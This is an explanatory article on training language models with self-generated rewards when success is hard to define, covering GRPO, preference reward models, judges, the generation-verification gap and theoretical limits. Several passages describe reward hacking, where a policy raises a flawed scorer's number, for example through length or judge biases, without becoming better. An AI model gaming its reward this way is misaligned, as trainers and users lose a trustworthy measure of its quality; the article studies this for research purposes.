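# Self-improvement of language models when the success criterion is unclear, and whether it generalises

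## Rewards, judges and unclear success criteria

A large language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a request, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check the answer.

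People also ask models to write stories, explain symptoms and plan research. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good story, so developers score such tasks using a second model trained on human preferences, a written list of criteria, or the judgement of the model they are training. Training is called self-improvement when the model supplies its own outputs and some or all of the reward. It can make a model better, but it can also teach the model to produce whatever a flawed scorer rates highly. Either effect may or may not carry over to tasks outside the training. Much depends on how the reward works and what is unclear about success.

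### From samples to a better model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. A reward is a number $r(x, y)$ assigned to a finished response. The whole response usually counts as a single action and receives one reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is much simpler than textbook reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many steps in an environment that reacts to each one.

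The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own samples. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's samples, of $\ln(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model rarely gave. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes $\ln 10$, about 2.3, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it needs about 0.23 of extra reward to offset the penalty.

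This objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore magnifies differences in reward, including those caused by scoring mistakes. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

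The KL penalty is therefore partly a safeguard. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping the policy near the language it learned in earlier training while the reward selects for success. But the penalty can also reduce the gains from training, and many recent projects omit it. *AgentMath* (2025) left it out to encourage exploration, and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured the penalty's effect directly. They trained a small model to write fiction, and its stories beat those of the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons on one benchmark. When they added a KL term, the figure fell to 50.5%, which is no improvement over the starting model.

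Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for turning scores into changes in the policy. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect from a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. It then gives each response an "advantage", which *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) defines as the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a judge scored four responses out of ten, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, a response that scored 7 would have an advantage of 1.

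| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The algorithm then makes the tokens of A more likely and those of B, C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A clipping rule keeps a single update from going too far. Once a token's probability has moved more than, say, 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective.

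The advantages depend only on differences between scores within the group, so adding two points to every score changes nothing. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which push the model nearly as strongly as those in the table, even if the 0.1-point differences arose by chance. Motwani and colleagues use a variant that skips the division. One wrong score also distorts the advantages of the other responses. If A deserved a 3, the correct advantages for B and C would have been +0.58, so the judge's error about A pushes the model away from two responses that the judge scored correctly.

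### Where the score comes from

The intended target is what the trainers want from a response, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. The two always differ a little, and researchers call it reward hacking when the policy finds ways to raise the proxy that bring responses no closer to the target, or move them further from it.

A verifiable reward comes from a rule that checks the answer. For competition mathematics, Yin and colleagues give a response 1 if its last boxed answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code the rule can be a test suite, and for formal proofs a theorem prover. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits this approach with making long training runs stable, because a policy has more trouble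 exploiting a fixed rule than a learned scorer. But the mathematics rule checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can still earn the full reward. The method also needs a reference answer or a test for every prompt, which rules out most of what people use models for.

A preference reward model is a learned scorer, and training a policy against one is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to a prompt and choose one. Developers then modify a language model to output a single number and train it to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT inherited, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two responses' scores.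 A one-point lead gives the first response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The trained reward model can score any response to any prompt without a reference answer. However, it can also learn to score the wrong features, and Wolfe mentions length and formatting. It also combines qualities that people might have wanted to weigh separately into one number.

Developers can also prompt a language model to score responses without training it specially for the task. Such a model is called a judge. It may compare two responses or grade one on a scale, with or without a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. When its scores serve as the reward, it is the training judge. A reference judge is a stronger or independent judge that researchers keep for evaluation. Its verdict is a better estimate of quality, but it can still be wrong. Wolfe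 lists known biases of judges: they favour responses in certain positions in the prompt, longer responses and their own writing, and they grade poorly on problems that they cannot solve themselves. In a GRPO group, such a bias matters only when the responses differ in the relevant respect. A bias towards length has no effect when four answers are equally long, for example, but a policy that samples at random will soon produce a longer one.

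### Four ways for success to be unclear

The success criterion for a task is clear if the trainers can write down a procedure for judging responses, settle on it before they see any responses, get a given group of people who are competent at the task to accept its verdict as what success means, and run it on every sample within a given training budget. The criterion is unclear if any of these conditions fails. The failures call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

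Sometimes the success criterion is clear, but checking whether it has been met takes too long or costs too much. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli. Proposing the diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

A criterion is tacit when people recognise success but cannot write it down. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from social media posts. Some checks failed because the practitioners held criteria they had never put into words, and one remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it". The missing information was in people's heads, so a better checking model would not have helped. Their verdicts were still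 usable, and preference reward models suit this situation best because they can infer the rule from people's choices.

Competent people may also disagree about the same response, even with the same information, because they apply different standards. The criterion is then contested, and the Bradley-Terry formula handles it badly because it assumes a single scale of quality, with people's judgments scattered around it. If half of all readers strongly prefer spare prose and half strongly prefer ornate prose, a spare story and an ornate one get equal scores, just as they would if no reader cared.

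Finally, people may settle on a standard only while doing the work. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for what they observed: people needed criteria to grade outputs but worked them out while grading. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing the outputs. Others came across names inside hashtags and had to decide whether those counted, which they had not considered before. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. The researchers doubt that longer sessions would have solved this, because the criteria changed in response to the particular outputs people saw.

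*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar revisions among domain experts and raises the possibility that they were reacting to the outputs they happened to see rather than learning what they wanted. The nine practitioners seem to have done both. Their decision about hashtags filled a gap in the standard, while changing "all" to "most" looks more like lowering the standard to what the model could meet. The second kind of change is worrying in training, because the policy's own output then helps set the standard for the policy.

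A measurement is noisy when the criterion is clear but individual readings scatter around the right value, as when a test sometimes fails because a server was slow. Averaging ten runs of the test reduces the noise, but repetition does not resolve a contested or unsettled criterion. Asking a thousand readers about the spare story and the ornate one gives a precise estimate of average opinion, which may be an opinion no reader holds. When the criterion is unsettled, grades from before and after it changes measure different things. Wei likewise lists agreement about what counts as good, speed of checking and low noise as separate properties of a task. One way to tell noise from disagreement is to show several people the same response twice, some weeks apart. If a person's two verdicts differ and they cannot say why, the difference is mostly noise. If each person is consistent but different people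 give different verdicts, the standard is contested.

### Five tasks

A competition mathematics problem with an answer key has a clear criterion, but checking can still go slightly wrong. Yin and colleagues examined an untrained 4-billion-parameter model on a standard set of competition problems and found that 1.8% of its answers followed correct reasoning but were marked wrong because of their formatting. This is a measurement error that a better answer-reading program would remove.

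Code with incomplete tests is harder to classify. Whether it passes the tests is clear, but the trainers also want code that works in situations the tests leave out and that the project's maintainers would accept. Wei treats code as easy to check provided the tests have ample coverage. Adding tests brings the proxy closer to the target for behaviour, so that part of the problem is a costly criterion. Readability and fit with the rest of the project are tacit, and no number of tests will capture them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, designed an experiment around this split. It took 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and graded the agents' code twice, once with the original authors' tests and once by manual review.

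HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which physicians marked whether a model's response met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks, covering 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, account for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a response with half its votes in favour has split its graders by definition, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this.

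They found that the odds of a split were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but did not change when the medicine itself was uncertain. So some of what looks like a dispute about standards is probably two doctors filling in missing facts differently. A fuller prompt would help only a little, since this factor explains only about 3% of the variation. The data cannot separate firm disagreement from momentary slips in the rest, because each physician marked each case only once. Judging a medical answer therefore involves a criterion that is hard to measure (what happened to the patient), a contested one and an unknown amount of noise.

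The short story is the standard example of a task without a checkable answer, and one figure is often repeated for how well experts agree when judging creative writing. Motwani and colleagues say that expert annotators reach a kappa of about 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what random marking would give and 1 is perfect agreement. They cite *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, where the kappa is only 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.54). The nearest figure to 0.6 in that paper is 0.58, which is a correlation between raters' total scores, not a kappa. The raters were ten creative writing students with experience of assessment, and each of the 65 stories was marked twice on a ten-item rubric.

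Other studies find similar agreement. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.41 among experts who applied a set of creativity tests to stories, with values between 0.27 and 0.66 on individual tests. In the human evaluation by Motwani and colleagues, three professional annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of story pairs, which is equivalent to a kappa of a little over 0.5 if each had to pick a winner. Agreement is moderate in all of these cases. The 0.48 may overstate how well judges would agree during training, because many of the comparisons behind it were easy. The stories came from twelve models and five human writers, and average totals ranged from 32 to 80 points out of 100. The members of a GRPO group all come from one policy and are likely to be much closer in quality.

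Replacing human readers with a language-model judge does not solve the problem either. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), readers who were not told who wrote each story found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable, with significant differences on only two of eleven dimensions. A language-model judge under the same conditions found significant differences on all eleven and favoured the machine's stories. There is no agreed standard for the stories, so the experiment cannot prove the judge wrong, but it does show that the judge's scores are a poor substitute for the opinions of the readers the stories are meant for.

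Research proposals have all of these problems. Finding out whether an idea was good requires doing the research and sometimes waiting years to see its influence. Experienced researchers talk of "taste", a tacit criterion. Reviewers can disagree about which questions are worth answering. The research may also change what its field counts as a good result. Trainers can much more easily reward parts of a proposal, such as the inclusion of a control condition, but a proposal can have all of these parts and still not be worth carrying out.

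### Is "unverifiable" a temporary label?

Some researchers think that whether a task counts as checkable depends more on the current state of models than on the task itself. Wei makes one version of this argument, pointing out that people can make a task checkable by doing work in advance. Once somebody has written the answer key or the test suite, checking takes little effort.

An experiment from 2026 supports a stronger version. A researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years and ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Each model had three attempts. In that experiment, a small image classifier learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two game-playing programs then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false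 one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

Graded pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholders for the hard parts. The reasoning model o1 built a real search procedure in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents act as partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The researcher concluded that the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards in 2023 because the attempts were too poor to tell apart, not because of the task itself.

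This matters for training because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Under a pass-or-fail reward, four failed attempts all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If the same attempts met 3, 5, 5 and 7 of the requirements, the advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the policy could start to learn. Finer grading can therefore provide a signal when pass-or-fail grading provides none, as long as the model is already good enough for its attempts to differ.

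One task with three attempts per model is little evidence, and the choice of task limits what can be concluded from it. The target was a published experiment with a known design, so its success criterion was clear from the start, even in 2023. The obstacles were that checking was laborious and success was rare, and both shrink as models improve and people write better checklists. Tacit criteria may also become less of an obstacle, since Shankar and colleagues saw people put their standards into words as they graded. Contested criteria are different, because once better models remove the faults that every reader can see, the reward must come from differences between two good stories or two defensible treatment plans, and competent people may disagree about exactly those comparisons.

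## How a model can learn from its own judgement

A language model that can write a story can also read two stories and pick one, so developers can use its choices as the reward. "Self-improvement" covers several arrangements of this kind, which differ in how much of the training signal the model supplies. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "self" does not rule out outside components such as teacher models, verifiers and reward models.

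In RLVR, the model supplies only its outputs, which is the least it can contribute. It can also supply the judge. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to judge the policy's stories during training, although people still wrote the rubric. In other methods, the judge changes along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. In each round, the model scores its own responses, and the newly trained model then generates and scores the responses in the next round.

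A model can even help choose the criterion. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that worked through 500 tasks with a checklist of qualities such as correctness, completeness and clarity. At task 128 it kept the existing criteria, added two more and replaced the rule for combining the scores. One of the new criteria concerns root causes in debugging and other technical explanations. The system did not change any model's weights, but a training process could revise its reward in the same way. A rising score could then mean either that the answers had improved or that the standard had become easier to meet.

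### The generation-verification gap

A model can gain from its own judgement only if it picks out responses that are better than the ones it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of a single response from the model. Now let the model draw $N$ responses to the same prompt and choose its favourite, and let $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ be the average quality of the favourites. The generation-verification gap is

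$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G},$$

and a model has a gap on a task if this difference is positive for some $N$. Skill at judging and skill at writing have no common unit, so the definition does not compare them directly. It asks how much better the responses become when the model is allowed to choose.

They tested this on short fiction with two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Each model wrote $N$ stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. A reference judge, GPT-5.2, then compared that story with five others for the same prompt. A model that chose at random would win half of these comparisons. Both models won more than half from $N = 2$ onwards, their win rates rose with $N$, and the larger model did better at every $N$. Neither model had been trained on its choices, so the advantage came from selection alone. However, GPT-5.2's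 judgement was the only measure of quality. The test shows that a small model's choices agree with a much stronger model's more often than chance would predict, but the two could share preferences that human readers lack.

For two draws, the gap is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{gap} = \mu \,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|}.$$

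Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the two responses and $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers the better one. $\mu$ measures how much the model's responses vary in quality, and $\nu$ measures how much better than chance the judge is, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot. Preferring the worse of two stories therefore lowers $\nu$ only slightly if they are nearly equal, but a lot if one is good and the other is terrible. If either factor is zero, the gap is zero, so even a perfect judge cannot improve a policy whose responses are all equally good.

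### A worked example

Suppose every story is either good or bad, and a model writes a good one with probability $p = 0.30$. It writes two stories and picks the one it judges better. If exactly one is good, it picks that one with probability $a = 0.7$. Training then copies the distribution of picks exactly, so the new model writes a good story as often as the old model picked one.

The pick is good if both stories are good, which happens with probability $p^2$, or if exactly one is good and the judge chooses it, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)a$. The new probability of a good story is therefore

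$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

The second term is the gap. If a good story has quality 1 and a bad one 0, then $\mu = 2p(1-p)$ and $\nu = a - \tfrac{1}{2}$, and multiplying them gives the same expression. The table shows the results of repeating the procedure for four rounds with different judges.

| Judge's accuracy $a$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
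| 0.7 throughout | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 throughout | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.7, then 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

A judge that is wrong on three in ten mixed pairs still nearly doubles the share of good stories in three rounds. Choosing at random leaves the share unchanged, and a judge that prefers bad stories makes the model worse through the same process. In the last row, the judge starts well but becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and by the fourth round the model has lost some of its gains.

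The gain also depends on what share of the model's stories are good to begin with, and is largest when half are. With $a = 0.7$, a model that writes a good story 1% of the time reaches only 1.4% after one round, and a model that never writes one gains nothing.

The example takes for granted four premises that the general argument for learning from one's own judgement also needs:

1. The model judges better than it generates, in the sense that its picks beat its average response.
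2. Its judgement tracks the intended target.
3. Its judgement still tracks the target after training has changed the policy.
4. Training turns selection into ability, so that the new model writes in one attempt what the old model could only pick out of several.

The first two premises amount to the same claim when a task has an answer key, but they are different claims for stories. The stories a model picks can get higher scores from a reference judge than its average story does, yet still not be what readers want.

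### When picks beat the average response

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the generation-verification gap the central measure of self-improvement and tested it on tasks with known answers. Each model generated 128 responses to each question and checked each response once. The gap was the rise in accuracy after the low-scoring responses were discarded. On mathematics problems, models such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters had gaps of zero or less with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the gap as a share of the distance to a perfect score rose steadily with pretraining compute when the more reliable checking methods were used. This fits the later result that the 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the smaller one on stories.

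A model may be unable to check answers even when checking is much easier than solving, so the gap is not always widest on such tasks. Solving a sudoku puzzle takes search, while checking a finished grid takes only a few comparisons. Yet on four-by-four sudoku, Song and colleagues found essentially no gap for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selection raised that to about 26%. The smaller models apparently could not check the grids, perhaps because their training text contained many worked mathematics solutions and few checked sudoku grids.

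On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues had predicted this because a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds nothing. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The difference between recognising and producing answers usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

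The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model choose among its own. A model that would recognise the right answer but never produces it has no right answer to select, like the storyteller with $p = 0$. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one, so they would reward both when judging their own answers.

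None of these experiments explains why a gap should exist for stories. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgement as a separate category because its criteria are tacit and people can recognise great prose that they could not write. Motwani and colleagues offer an informal explanation: a writer must search a vast space for something both good and new, while a judge only has to compare existing texts. This is plausible, but the sudoku result is a reason to test the model in question before relying on such arguments.

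### What errors in judgement cost

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured what a model loses by using its own judgement instead of correct answers. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions, voted repeatedly on whether each was correct, and kept only those on which its votes mostly agreed. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the correct answers in place of the votes.

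The model with 4 billion parameters solved 31.0% of the test puzzles before training. One round of training on its own votes raised this to 40.7%, and one round on correct labels raised it to 46.6%. Since only the labels differed, the gap of about six points is due to the model's misjudgements. More elaborate versions of self-judged training improved on the 40.7%, but the best reached 44.8%, while training with correct labels reached 53.3%.

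Within this model family, self-judgement worked much better for the larger model. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions in response to its own feedback reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% that correct labels produced. But each puzzle has exactly one solution, so there was no doubt about whether "correct" meant what the researchers wanted.

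Nobody can run the same comparison on stories, because there are no correct labels to replace the model's votes. The best available substitute is to ask readers. In the human evaluation by Motwani and colleagues, annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the frozen judge's rubric-guided preferences must have overlapped usefully with theirs. The result doesn't show how much more the model would have improved with a judge that shared the annotators' tastes exactly.

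A judge that does well on the starting model's responses may also do badly on later ones. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and gave it responses from progressively stronger models, its selections helped less and less because the remaining errors were harder to spot. Optimisation also shifts the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. The $\nu$ in the formula above can then fall to zero or become negative, as in the last row of the table.

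### From selection to ability

Generating 50 responses to every question and picking the best takes a lot of compute. Training the model on the picks is meant to get similar quality from a single response. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this process sharpening. The training makes the model more likely to give the responses that it already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the model's rating of a response is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole response.

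A model may need training to favour responses to which it already assigns high probability, because it writes one token at a time and a probable beginning can lead to improbable complete responses. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, so that each of these complete responses has probability 0.06. The other 40% of the time it starts with "B" and always continues in the same way, so that this response has probability 0.40. A program that always takes the most probable next token will start with "A" and miss the most probable complete response. Sampling several complete responses and comparing their probabilities will usually find it quickly.

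Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and trained the model on the responses they kept. They compared the trained model with the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. For the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school arithmetic. These are relative gains, so a 19% rise from an accuracy of 40% would mean about 48%. The trained model was more accurate without having to select from many responses, although the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and so somewhat overstate the gains.

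Choosing by probability also failed in some cases. Before any training, some models did worse when they chose from more samples. Weak models' probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. GPT-3.5 tended to pick short answers to the arithmetic questions, because short texts have higher probability, and these answers left out the working that would have led it to the right answer. The method has a more basic problem with fiction, because there is little reason to expect the most probable story to be a good one.

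Sharpening also depends on how often the starting model produces its top response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the response to which the model assigns the highest probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the model needs 1,000 draws on average to produce the response once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by drawing responses and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to $C$. A method that actively explores can do better when the model has a suitable mathematical structure.

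Repeating the process helps less each time. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own selections, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, so they had lost some rare correct solutions. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by more than the gap predicted because they had also learned to put answers in the required format, which raised their accuracy independently of judgement.

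*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this levelling-off with a pair of equations. It assumes that the model's single responses and its picks both improve at a rate that depends on the gap in quality between them, and that the single responses improve faster. The gap then shrinks exponentially and both curves flatten, at a better final level if the initial gap was larger. The equations fit the paper's training runs well. But the paper measures quality by the probability the model assigns to its own responses, so a model that becomes more confident in its mistakes counts as improving.

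### What the guarantees guarantee

A similar caution applies to the most ambitious theoretical result on repeated self-rewarding. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a model that rewards each response with the logarithm of its own current probability, trains on $n$ examples and repeats this for $T$ rounds. They call a prompt a failure if the final model gives its own most probable response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the share of failures is at most about

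$$\frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $u$ stays the same from round to round, while $v_T$ reflects the influence of the starting model, whose coverage coefficient is $\kappa_0$. The proof assumes that the family of models contains the ideal result of an update (realisability). It also assumes that, in every round, the top response to each prompt has probability at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ above the runner-up's. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, and $v_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start, which a single round cannot reliably do.

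The assumptions weaken that conclusion considerably. The minimum confidence $c$ applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $v_T$ can never be larger than $u$. Further rounds can therefore reduce the bound by half at most. The bound is also of no use for long texts. If each of the 500 tokens in a model's most probable story has probability 0.9, the whole story has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and the bound would be uninformative until $n$ reached roughly $10^{23}$ examples. The bound is more relevant to short answers, but it guarantees only that the model will become confident in its top answer, whether or not that answer is right.

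### Can a model learn without new information?

A model that trains only on its own responses and scores learns no new facts about the world. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let $X$ be what readers want, $Y$ the starting model and $Z$ a model that developers produce from $Y$ alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training of this kind can lose information about what readers want, but it cannot add any.

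Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if one family of models writes the responses, sets the standard and judges the results, a rising score may reflect "increasing internal agreement rather than increasing competence". They think lasting improvement needs checks that can prove the model wrong, such as experiments, measurements or proof checkers.

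The usual reply is that a model can contain information it cannot yet use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In the standard mathematical sense, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but they are useless to an army that cannot break the code. If we count only the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract, computation can create usable information, and the inequality no longer holds. Similarly, the clues in a sudoku puzzle already determine the solution, but the solver still has to compute it. Huang and colleagues see self-improvement this way, as making a model's hidden knowledge easier to reach.

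Zenil and colleagues accept that limited computation can make existing information accessible, but whether a model's own scores can show that this has happened is still disputed. Work on usable information does not settle this question. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, but cautions that the measure does not show whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, a model could extract a lot of structure from its own stories without learning anything about what makes readers enjoy them.

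Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several methods that use no outside feedback amount to searching for the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. If a model's answers are that Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Anna, at least one must change, and what the model learned in pretraining helps determine which. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. The search should lead to correct answers when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generates them, and fail when it is not. However, their main theorem covers training with some correct labels, and extending it to training with none relies on a conjecture.

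This suggests that self-judgement is likely to help when a model has learned more than its first attempts show. A model may well have learned more about good prose than it first uses, because pretraining text includes book reviews, edited drafts and long arguments about style. But more computation cannot establish whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy if nobody has studied that diet. It also cannot establish which of two defensible styles a particular group of readers prefers unless the training text or the prompt contains some clue.

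Many systems described as self-improving also receive outside information that the inequality stated above leaves out. For example, Motwani and colleagues gave their frozen judge human-written criteria for what to look for in a story. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the people who wrote the criteria, and an experiment that keeps the criteria fixed cannot measure how much.

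## Rewards set by preference models, written principles and rubrics

Trainers can put people's standards into a reward by collecting choices between pairs of responses, writing general principles, showing a model examples of good grading, or listing what the answer to a particular prompt should contain. Every method produces a number that training can maximise and leaves part of the standard for a model to fill in.

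### Learning a score from choices

The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. To train a preference reward model, developers work backwards. They know which response people chose, and they adjust the model until its scores make that choice likely. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

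The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by two points. Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. A pair ranked wrongly by two points therefore has about seven times as much influence as one ranked correctly by two points.

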